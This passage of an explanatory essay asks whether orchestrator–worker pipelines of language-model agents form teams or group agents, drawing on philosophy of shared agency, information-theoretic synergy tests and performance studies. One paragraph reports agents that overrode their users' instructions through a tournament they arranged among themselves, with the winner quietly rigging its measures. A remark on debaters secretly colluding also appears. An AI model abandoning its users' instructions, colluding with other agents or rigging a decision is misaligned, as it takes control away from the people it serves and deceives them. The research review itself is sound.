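- each of us intends that our detailed plans mesh and that we respond to each other as we go;
- all this is common knowledge between us.

If I plan to paint the whole house red and you plan to paint it all blue, our plans don't mesh. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out, Bratman does not require our motives to fit together, so I may want the money and you may want a handsome house.

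An ordinary worker fails Bratman's first condition because its brief gives it the aim of reporting on Japan and South Korea, not the aim that *we* compare six countries. Its intentions cannot interlock with those of workers it has never heard of. The workers' plans do mesh, but only because the lead divided the countries to avoid overlap, and no worker intends this. The lead and a worker may respond to each other through follow-up questions, but the workers do not respond to one another and cannot help if one gets stuck.

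This does not show that workers never act together. Ludwig explains in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* that Bratman set out to give sufficient conditions, so there may be other kinds of shared activity. Bratman's examples are small and friendly, such as singing a duet or building a boat, and he sets aside groups in which some people have authority over others, as an orchestrator has over its workers.

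Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, considers large enterprises in which many participants do not care whether the whole succeeds. The paper opens with a passage from Marx about wage-labourers whose cooperation "is entirely brought about by the capital that employs them". On Marx's account, they see the connection between their jobs as the capitalist's plan and, in practice, as the capitalist's authority. Shapiro argues that such people can still act together if someone designs a plan for the group, and the members accept their parts in it and defer to whoever has the authority to fill gaps and settle conflicts. A clerk can do this even while wanting the firm to fail. Authority makes the members' plans mesh, so the members need not intend that themselves.

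Workers come much closer to meeting Shapiro's conditions than Bratman's. The lead designs the plan, each worker takes on its own part and follows the lead's later directions, and the lead resolves conflicts between reports. But members of a group with a shared plan must have some access to the plan, and an ordinary worker sees only its own brief. Developers could largely fix this by adding a sentence about the wider task to every brief and providing a plan file that all the workers can open. Each worker would then also foresee its contribution, as Pettit requires of a member. No comparable change would make a dairy herd a team, because a cow cannot accept a part in a plan.

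Giving one agent authority over the others may change little in practice. Anthropic gave groups of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The wording made little difference, and the games were bad every time. The agents may have followed the CEO's orders and still built a bad game, so the result doesn't show whether they accepted its authority.

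### The pipeline as a further agent

Acting together does not by itself create an additional agent. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, which gives it beliefs and aims that it can update. A pipeline seems to have this flexibility. If a report leaves out the Chilean penalties, the pipeline looks for them, and if the user asks about tyres tomorrow, it will divide the work differently.

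A group agent also needs members who go along with what it requires of them, and a voice that settles what it believes and wants. Pettit takes the simplest kind of voice from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In Hobbes's account, a company of merchants or a state can form by establishing one spokesperson, who sets and updates the group's purposes and beliefs and distributes tasks to the members. When members accept the spokesperson's authority, the group acquires these attitudes through the spokesperson's words rather than already having them.

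The lead closely resembles Hobbes's spokesperson, which is a problem for the group-agent reading. Pettit concedes that a group under one spokesperson might really be "an individual agent, the dictator", who has persuaded others to act on the dictator's desires and beliefs. Hobbes may have meant no more than this. Martell (2009), in *Hobbes on the Simulation of Collective Agency*, argues that for Hobbes such groups only simulate agency.

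To see what a group can have that a dictator's followers lack, consider how three workers might decide without a lead. Suppose each reads the same material on a country's recycling rule and judges whether the rule covers car batteries (*p*), whether it is already in force (*q*), and whether both are true (*p* and *q*), in which case it binds makers of car batteries today. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, use this pattern of votes:

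| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | yes | yes |
| Worker B | yes | no | no |
| Worker C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each worker's views are consistent, but a majority accepts *p*, a majority accepts *q*, and a majority denies that both are true. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can adopt the majority view on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

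List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns individual judgments into group judgments and meets three conditions. *Universal domain* means the procedure accepts every combination of individually rational views. *Anonymity* means it doesn't matter who holds which view. *Systematicity* means the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition. No such procedure always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

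The proof for three workers starts from the fact that anonymity and systematicity together make acceptance depend only on the number of supporters. In the table, *p*, *q* and the denial of "*p* and *q*" each have two supporters. If two are enough, the group accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group does not accept the denial, so completeness forces it to accept "*p* and *q*". It must then accept *p* as well, even though *p* has only two supporters, so the procedure fails in both cases.

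A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It may give up systematicity by voting only on *p* and *q* and deducing the rest. Here, it would then accept "*p* and *q*" although two of the three workers reject it. List and Pettit give a more extreme example, in which three employees who own a company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each premise wins two votes to one, but each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the company reasons from the majority views on the premises, it concludes that it should make the sacrifice anyway.

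Pettit suggests that a group take a straw vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against earlier ones. If they conflict, the members discuss which verdict to drop. Whatever they choose, the group will end up disagreeing with a majority of its members about something. Pettit concludes that the group has to make up its own mind, and this is the strongest ground for speaking of a further agent. Fourie reports an objection by the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who holds that actions always originate in the members and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. The employees did choose the procedure, and they carry out its result. Still, nobody could predict the company's decision by asking each of them whether to accept the sacrifice, without also knowing the procedure.

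A lead that decides alone avoids the dilemma by violating anonymity. If worker *i* holds the set of judgments *J*ᵢ and the lead holds *J*ₗ, the procedure is *F*(*J*₁, *J*₂, *J*₃, *J*ₗ) = *J*ₗ. The group's judgments are the lead's, so they are consistent whenever the lead's are. Dictatorship is the degenerate case because reversing all the workers' judgments would not change the result. It meets the formal demands on a group's judgments, but "the group believes *p*" means only that the lead believes *p*.

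The lead is still a dictator in List and Pettit's sense, even though the workers' reports can change its judgment. In their framework, the inputs to a group decision are the judgments that members hold when the group decides. By then the lead has read the reports, and its judgment goes straight into the answer whatever the workers' judgments are. The workers influence the decision without having a say in it, as ambassadors do when their letters lead an absolute monarch to change policy.

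The reply is stronger if only the workers count as members and the lead counts as the procedure that combines their views, because then no worker dictates the result. A lead that notices the clash in the table, asks B and C to check again, and then settles on a consistent set is running a kind of straw vote. But the lead, unlike a procedure, has opinions, and may discard a report because it finds the claim implausible. If the group has formed a view of its own, there must be cases where the lead has to follow that view against its own judgment.

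An experimenter could test for this by giving the same reports to a copy of the lead and asking for its own verdict on each question. If the lead writes the final answer alone, the verdict and the answer will match, apart from random variation between runs. They can differ if a script counts the workers' votes on *p* and *q* and the lead must reason from the totals, or if a verifier can block an answer that the lead prefers. List and Pettit describe a similar intermediate arrangement, in which one person decides only when the votes clash and the members may appeal. Company directors have roughly this kind of limited authority.

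Anthropic saw something closer to a constructed voice in a group that had no lead. In its trials with incompatible instructions, each agent had to convert the same program to a different programming language. In several runs the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance tournament, and the two losers gave up their users' instructions and let the winner have the program. The result bound agents whose own aims went against it, whereas a lead's decision never binds the lead against its own aims. The tournament was not entirely fair, because the winning agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour its own language. The users who had asked for the other two languages had no say in the tournament, so the group overruled them as well as its own members.

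### Replacement, copies and refusal

A developer can test a pipeline by replacing its lead halfway through a run. Using a fresh copy of the same model reveals little about the group, because a language-model lead's working state is mostly the text in its context window, and a copy given the same text will carry on much as before. It is more informative to install a different model and give it only what the rest of the pipeline holds, such as the plan file and the workers' reports. On the tool reading, the old aim survives only if the new lead adopts it. Workers that know the plan, as in Shapiro's kind of team, could bring the new lead up to date or object if it changed course. Pettit expects more of a group agent, which should keep updating its attitudes through changes of personnel and honour its commitments. If the first lead promised the user that the comparison would cover only car batteries,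 the second should be bound by that promise. In an ordinary pipeline, the promise survives only if it is in the text the new lead receives. A user or a script also has to install the new lead, and most pipelines, unlike companies, have no rules for choosing a successor.

Making every worker a copy of the lead does not by itself make the pipeline one agent. Forks, which start with the lead's whole conversation, come closest, but they begin to differ as soon as they read different sources. Their similarity does not make them coordinate, either. Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, or working copy, of the code. People would have avoided this collision by picking different names. La Malfa and colleagues cite an older system, Camel, in which two models working as partners sometimes swapped roles by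 accident.

Copies of the lead make the tool reading harder to defend, because a fork has the same aim as the lead and as good a claim to be an agent. They help the team reading, because a fork knows the whole task and so comes closer than an ordinary worker to intending that the group complete it. But they weaken the case that the group is a further agent. List and Pettit point out that the discursive dilemma disappears if members' views converge enough, and copies that read the same sources will usually agree. The group then seldom has to overrule anyone, and any member's opinion would serve as the group's.

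A worker may also refuse its brief, for instance if the lead asks it to collect people's home addresses. Software tools fail too, but a search engine that returns an error for a badly formatted request will accept the same request in the right format. A worker that objects to collecting addresses will probably still object if the lead rewords the request. To predict this, the lead has to consider what the worker is trying to avoid, which means treating it as an agent. Refusal is compatible with the team reading, since in Shapiro's kind of group a member can accept someone's authority in most matters without accepting every order.

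The group-agent reading depends mainly on what happens to the objection. If the lead gives the same brief to one worker after another until one agrees, the refusals affect only who does the work. If the objection goes to a verifier or a person who can change the plan, the members have something like the right of appeal that List and Pettit describe, and the lead no longer decides alone. Workers that run on the same model complicate this, because they will probably all refuse for the same reason. If they do, the lead has to change the brief or drop the subtask, so the workers in effect hold a veto that no rule gave them and that they never discussed.

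## Can the integration of a group of agents be measured?

So far, deciding whether a pipeline is one agent or several has depended on judgement, for instance about how much the workers know of the plan. Two recent papers propose formal tests. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures the information about a group's future that is available from its members jointly but not from any one of them alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent when a simpler model, containing one rational agent, predicts what the group will do even after someone changes its circumstances. Riedl's test mainly concerns whether the workers adjust to one another, and the causal test concerns whether the whole has an aim. Neither paper tests a group with a lead agent, and adding one causes problems for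 both tests.

### Information that no agent holds alone

Riedl's test relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The mutual information between *X* and *Y*, written I(*X*; *Y*), is zero if knowing *X* doesn't help to guess *Y*.

Suppose Canada and Germany each independently make either the manufacturer or the state pay for collecting old batteries, with even odds. One worker reads the Canadian law, another reads the German law, and the user wants to know whether the rules match. Either finding alone leaves the odds of a match at 50–50, but the two together settle the question. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the findings and *Y* is the answer, then the mutual information is I(*X*₁; *Y*) = 0 and I(*X*₂; *Y*) = 0, but I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = 1 bit. Logicians call this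 pattern XOR (exclusive or) because the rules differ when one country or the other, but not both, makes the manufacturer pay.

Information that sources carry only jointly is synergy. Redundancy is information that each source carries by itself, as when two workers have read the same treaty, and unique information is what only one of them has. These parts add up to the total:

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

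Redundancy plus the first worker's unique information equals I(*X*₁; *Y*), and redundancy plus the second worker's unique information equals I(*X*₂; *Y*). With the equation for the total, I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*), that makes three equations for four unknowns, so researchers need another rule, usually one that fixes redundancy. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(*X*₁; *Y*) and I(*X*₂; *Y*).

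The amount of synergy measured in a group depends on the definition used. Suppose a recycling law binds manufacturers today only if it covers car batteries and is already in force, with even odds on each. Either fact alone gives 0.31 bits about whether the law binds, and both together give 0.81. If redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two single-fact amounts, redundancy is 0.31 bits and synergy is 0.50. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, analyze the same pattern but define synergy as the most that a message could reveal about the outcome while revealing nothing about either fact alone. They get 0.31 bits of synergy. They advise researchers to name their measure and check the result with one from another family.

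Synergy in this sense requires no contact between the agents. The workers on Canada and Germany never communicated, and the milk yields of two cows in separate barns have synergy about whether the yields are equal. Riedl therefore tests whether agents' present states jointly predict their future states. Other researchers use "synergy" to mean that a team outperforms its best member. The leaderless teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) had no synergy of this kind, scoring 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member on machine-learning benchmarks.

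### Ten agents guess a number

Robert Goldstone and colleagues developed a game for studying human groups. Each player picks a whole number, and the picks must add up to a hidden target. Riedl had language models play it. Each agent chose a number from 0 to 50 and saw only its own past guesses and whether the group's total had been too high or too low. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing.

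A group whose members all reason alike will usually fail to reach a target sum. If ten agents have a target of 83 and all guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all guess 9, the total is 90, which is too high. The group can alternate between these guesses forever. It succeeds if, for example, seven agents stay at 8 while three move to 9, but nobody can arrange who moves.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions, all on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The plain prompt gave the rules and advised each agent to guess the midpoint of the range still open. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt, named for the psychological term for reasoning about other minds, included a persona and told each agent to consider what others might guess, what roles they might be playing,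 and how to complement them.

Riedl converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into high and low. The pairwise test then measures how well two agents' states in one round predict both their states in the next:

I(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ; *T*ᵢⱼ) = Unᵢ + Unⱼ + Redᵢⱼ + Synᵢⱼ

Here *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ are the two agents' current states, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the pair of states one round later. The group's score is the median of Synᵢⱼ over its 45 pairs. The whole-group test uses the group's error, which is the total minus the target. If *V* is the error in this round and *V*′ the error in the next, the score is

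*S* = I(*V*; *V*′) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ; *V*′)

*S* is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the sum of the agents' separate predictions does. A negative score is inconclusive, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times. Riedl and Rosas add that a positive score may mean very little if the agents' separate terms are close to zero, since the group's present error may simply predict its next error well.

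Riedl also calculated I₃, the information that three agents jointly carry about the next error, and G₃, the amount by which I₃ exceeds what the best pair among them carries.

Short records inflate estimates of information, so almost any group would appear to have some synergy. To correct for this, Riedl scored shuffled copies of each game. One method swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another shuffled the order of the rounds in blocks of two, which breaks up longer patterns of mutual adjustment. Riedl then subtracted the median score of 200 shuffled copies from the real score. The *p*-values below give the probability of a result at least this strong if the groups were no different from the shuffled copies.

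| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group score *S* above shuffled copies | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Joint information of three agents, I₃, above shuffled copies | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn language-model groups from aggregates into collectives. The synergy scores alone do not support this, because they are weakest in the theory-of-mind groups, which Riedl considers the most integrated. The conclusion depends instead on I₃, which was reliably above zero only in those groups, and on a separate statistical test, which showed that their members differed most consistently from one another. G₃ was about zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so three agents together predicted the group's next error no better than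 the best pair did. These groups seem to be stable because their members align on the shared feedback, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

The whole-group evidence also comes almost entirely from pooling. Only 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014).

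The rules for redundancy can also produce synergy where none exists. Suppose two agents are in separate rooms, and in each of many runs, each picks high or low at random and repeats its pick in the next round. Each agent's state gives one bit about the pair's next state, and both states together give two bits. The sensible conclusion is that each agent provides one unique bit. But the smaller-of-two rule sets redundancy at one bit, which leaves no unique information and one bit of synergy. The slightly different rule in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the smaller-of-two rule can yield redundancy between unrelated sources.

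Shuffling the rounds only partly corrects for this, because it breaks up each agent's own habits as well as any link between agents. Riedl's stricter control compares the groups with simulated agents that search by a fixed rule and ignore one another. With that control, and with guesses sorted into three levels rather than two, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed pairwise synergy (*p* = 0.025). This is the paper's best evidence that a prompt made agents complement one another, but it is modest and comes from a single game.

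Other models gave similar results if they were more capable. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents solved between 51% and 75% of their games and showed synergy on most tests. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14% and mostly swung back and forth. Qwen3 agents often got stuck reconsidering their guesses, because a guess that had been too low could later be too high if other agents had changed theirs. Riedl got them past this by adding an instruction to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated it more than once.

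People play the game differently from language models. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared human groups with groups of older models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. In groups of 10 to 17 people who learned the size of their error each round, 19% of players kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer people making adjustments. No model did this. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in the next round, whereas the models corrected 139% and overshot. The human division of labour can be seen in the guesses without estimating synergy.

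### One rational agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues begin with a detailed causal model of a group, which specifies each agent's policy, what its actions affect, and how its policy would change if something else changed. They then look for a simpler model in which one agent replaces several. The simpler model is valid if it doesn't matter whether we change the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify the change and apply it to the simple model:

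P(τ(*D*) after *y*) = P(*M* after ω(*y*))

*D* is what happens in the detailed model and *M* is what happens in the simple one. The function τ translates outcomes from the detailed model to the simple one, and ω does the same for a change *y*. In this account, an agent is anything whose policy is, in every circumstance, the best response to some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). A stone would qualify if its utility were the same for all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two circumstances. Their account doesn't require intentions or mutual awareness, as Bratman's and Pettit's do.

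Their main example is the actor–critic program, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The critic predicts the reward of each action. The actor tries to maximise this prediction and the critic tries to make it accurate, so neither pursues the reward itself.

Suppose action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.6, and the chance of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 otherwise. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41 for A and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62 for B, and the actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the two chances of reward, the predictions become 0.69 for A and 0.48 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward and knew the probabilities would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove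 that these choices match for any probabilities. The actor and critic therefore form a collective agent whose aim, the reward, belongs to neither part.

Two agents that share an aim do not necessarily act as one. In an example from the paper's appendix, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets one point if both choose 0, two points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each gives the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so the one-agent model fails to predict what the pair does. The model does predict it if each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice.

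Jørgensen and colleagues also rule out collective agency in some groups. They prove that if every part's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other parts' policies or the rest of the system, no valid simple model can treat the group as a non-trivial agent. This is because a combination of policies that never change cannot itself change, and a non-trivial agent's policy has to. The proof also assumes that every change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the translation between the two models doesn't lump together different circumstances on which the group's decision depends.

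A policy here is distinct from an action. Clerks who each follow a fixed rulebook act differently from case to case, but their rulebooks do not change when the firm's circumstances do. The proposition therefore excludes a collective agent made only of such clerks.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to show that collective agency comes in degrees. Each country votes on its pollution level *q*, and *Q* is the total for all five. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², so citizens benefit from pollution at home up to a point but are harmed by total pollution. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The simulated experimenter lowers *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and the countries vote again.

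In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same shape. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 shifts in citizens' preferences to predict how each shift alters the country's utility, then tested it on 500 new shifts. The baseline always predicts that pollution stays at its original levels.

| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
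|---|---|---|---|
| VCG voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments between them make honesty the best choice, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same shape as each one, so a good fit is mathematically guaranteed, and the simulation is mainly a check on the method. The median voting result is more informative because nobody knew beforehand that a country voting this way would behave very nearly as if it had a utility function.

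Under the random-dictator rule, each country picks a citizen at random and adopts that person's preferences. The one-agent model fails because it cannot predict who will be picked. If the same citizen ruled every time, the country's utility function would be that citizen's, and the one-agent model could fit perfectly.

Another appendix discusses language-model agents but reports no experiments with them. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their account to debate, a proposed safety method in which models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters secretly work towards a shared goal, which the proposition could in principle help to rule out. The researchers also note that their models describe settled behaviour, not agents still adapting to one another. This limits how well the account applies to a pipeline that runs for only a few minutes.

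### What a lead does to the synergy test

To run Riedl's test on a pipeline, an experimenter has to choose the parts and the target, because, as Riedl and Rosas stress, the theory doesn't supply them. In a pipeline that works in rounds, for example, the parts could be the workers' findings and the group signal *V* could be the lead's draft answer.

If the lead also counts as a part, the whole-group score can never be positive. The draft, *V*, is part of the lead's state, *L*, so it cannot predict the next draft, *V*′, better than *L* does: I(*V*; *V*′) ≤ I(*L*; *V*′). Subtracting the lead's term and then the workers' terms therefore leaves at most zero. If the lead doesn't count as a part, the score may be positive merely because the lead keeps its draft from one round to the next. The whole-group score is almost useless here because the result depends on whether the lead is counted as a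 part.

The pairwise score can also mislead. If two workers' findings lead the orchestrator to write new briefs for both, the workers' joint state will predict their joint future, even though the orchestrator did all the combining. A better test would measure the synergy between workers that remains once the orchestrator's state is known. As a control, the experimenter could replace one worker's findings with those of its counterpart in another run on the same question, which keeps the role but cuts the link to the other workers. Positive synergy beyond this control would count in favour of an integrated whole, because one worker's next step would then depend on another's findings by a route that bypasses the orchestrator.

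The design of a pipeline can decide the result in advance. In *ODSA* (2026), a problem-solving system, only the orchestrator has memory. Each worker is a fresh call to the same model and sees only the problem and the action it must carry out. Workers keep no state between rounds, so any link between rounds must run through the orchestrator. In one arrangement in *Agents that Matter* (2026), a lead directs the workers, but they also receive one another's findings between rounds, so synergy could arise directly between them. The same study includes a version in which workers hear only from the lead, and Riedl's test could usefully compare the two.

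Published work hasn't yet measured integration in an orchestrator–worker pipeline. Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) apply the synergy framework to the inside of language models, the guessing game and human–AI pairs, none of which has a lead agent. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) comes closer, since one of its arrangements is a star with a single agent at the centre. Its score for interactions among three or more agents was 0 for random pairs, about 0.73 to 0.91 for stars, and 1 for fully connected groups of three and five in the main round. But the score was the same for all 22 models in the experiment, because it measures how the experimenters connected the agents, not what the agents did with the connections.

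Other researchers measure how much information survives as it passes from one model to another. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates how much information a summary preserves when one model condenses a text for another. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) treats a single agent as the limiting case of a chain of workers, in which the messages between steps lose no information. These measures, like those of duplicated work and errors, can help explain how well a team performs, but they don't show whether its members are integrated.

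A pipeline can lose synergy that its workers hold. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) examines the loss when agents report probabilities instead of their evidence. In an extreme case, one worker finds Canada's rule, another finds Germany's, and each is asked for the probability that the rules match. Each would correctly answer 50%, and the lead would learn nothing from either answer. If each reported the rule it had found, the lead would know whether they match.

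### Whose aim does the causal test find?

The causal test suits a pipeline better, because an experimenter can easily change an agent's circumstances, for example by raising the price per token, removing a set of sources, adding a new preference to the user's request, or telling a worker to favour cheap rules over strict ones. The experimenter would fit a model that treats the pipeline as one agent to its responses, then check whether the model predicts responses to new changes better than a baseline that expects no response. The agents have to notice each change, because otherwise no policy changes and, by the proposition, there is no collective agent to find.

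An ordinary pipeline would probably pass the test, but passing would be little evidence of integration. The lead knows what the user wants, adjusts the briefs when circumstances change, and writes the answer. A model that treats the lead as the only agent and the workers as part of its surroundings should therefore predict the pipeline well. The critic likewise isn't an agent in the simple model, but unlike the actor, the lead already has the group's aim. A lead that decides alone is a dictator in List and Pettit's sense, and a fixed dictator passes the causal test without any contribution from the others' aims.

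The lead would solve the problem of the two agents stuck at 0 and 0 by telling both to choose 1. The one-agent model would then fit, but only because the lead had made both choices.

Some experiments suggest that much of what a pipeline achieves depends on the lead. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the size of the workers under a lead with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When the lead reasoned step by step before acting, the pipeline scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Without that reasoning, worker size made more difference, with scores of 7.9 and 13.3. These results show that replacing the workers can leave the score almost unchanged. They don't identify the agent that the causal test would find, because the experiment measured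 scores and not aims.

To tell a collective agent from its lead, the experimenter must also run a copy of the lead alone on fixed reports, make the same changes to its circumstances, and fit a utility function to its choices. If that function predicts the whole pipeline as well as the group's own function does, the test has measured the lead rather than the group. Evidence for an integrated whole would look more like median voting, in which changing the citizens' preferences changes the country's utility in a regular way. The pipeline's apparent aim should shift when the workers' aims do, even if the lead's aim stays the same, and it should persist when the lead is replaced.

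The replacement matters because the workers' reports may also persuade a lead to shift. In *ODSA*, the orchestrator never attempts the problem, so workers write every answer the system returns. But the orchestrator chooses which answer to accept, and one with different standards would probably give the whole system a different apparent aim.

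## Does a directed team do better than a single agent?

Developers build pipelines because they expect better answers, so they measure performance far more often than integration. A high score alone doesn't make the agents a whole, and the source of the gain is more informative. A team that does better only because several agents can read more than one can is still an aggregate. Direction adds something the workers lacked when the lead spots a contradiction between two reports and sends a worker back to the sources.

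### Anthropic's Research system

The best-known gain comes from Anthropic's Research feature, described in the June 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 makes a plan, saves it to a memory module and launches workers running on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, to search in parallel. Once the lead has written the answer, a citation agent matches its claims to the source passages that support them.

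On Anthropic's internal set of research questions, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The advantage was greatest on questions that break into many separate searches, such as naming all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among its workers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. If Anthropic scored the test out of 100, a gain of 90.2% means that the single agent got at most 52.6, which left plenty of room for improvement.

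Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. If these averages held on the internal test, the team scored only about half as many points per token.

Anthropic also looked for what drives performance on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web. Token use alone explained about 80% of the variance in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The remaining 5% might understate the effect of coordination, because coordination could work through token use, for example if a good plan lets workers search longer without repeating themselves. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

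Even if nearly all of the 90.2% gain came from extra tokens, it would still be real, and a team might be the only practical way to get it, since one agent's context window fills up and its recall gets worse. But the gain would come mostly from scale. To test whether the team's organisation adds anything more, an experimenter has to give the single agent as many tokens as the team.

### A single agent with the team's budget

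In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) capped only the tokens a system could use for intermediate reasoning, and either gave them all to a single agent or split them among several. The questions required the models to chain several facts together, without search or other tools. The arrangement most like an orchestrator–worker pipeline had a planner that split the question, workers that solved the parts in parallel, and an aggregator that combined their results. In another, two agents answered and criticised each other's answers, and an aggregator made the final decision. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

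| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Planner and parallel workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The teams did better than the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent beat the planner and workers, though its lead shrank as the budget grew.

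Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team's members write on the basis of *C*. Because *M* depends on *Y* only through *C*, the data processing inequality applies:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

The messages *M* cannot carry more information about the answer than the evidence *C* they came from. An agent that has *C* could write the same messages itself and apply whatever rule the lead uses to get an answer from them, and it would be right just as often. The best use of *C* is therefore at least as likely to give a right answer as the best use of *M*.

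This argument depends on two assumptions that often fail for real pipelines. First, it assumes the best possible use of *C*, but models use a long context imperfectly. To imitate this weakness, Tran and Kiela corrupted the context of Qwen3, an open model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team whose members worked in sequence, but at 70% the team was clearly ahead. The single agent kept its lead, however, when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic.

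Second, the theorem compares a team with an agent that has all the team's evidence. In the Research system, the workers open pages that the single agent never reaches, so their messages contain information that it lacks. The experiment had no tools, so it left out the Research system's main advantage. It shows that dividing up the thinking reduces performance, but it doesn't test whether dividing up the reading improves it.

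Across 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential team got right. On those 72, the team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. On 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response, so the extra breadth helps only if the last agent in the chain keeps what the others found.

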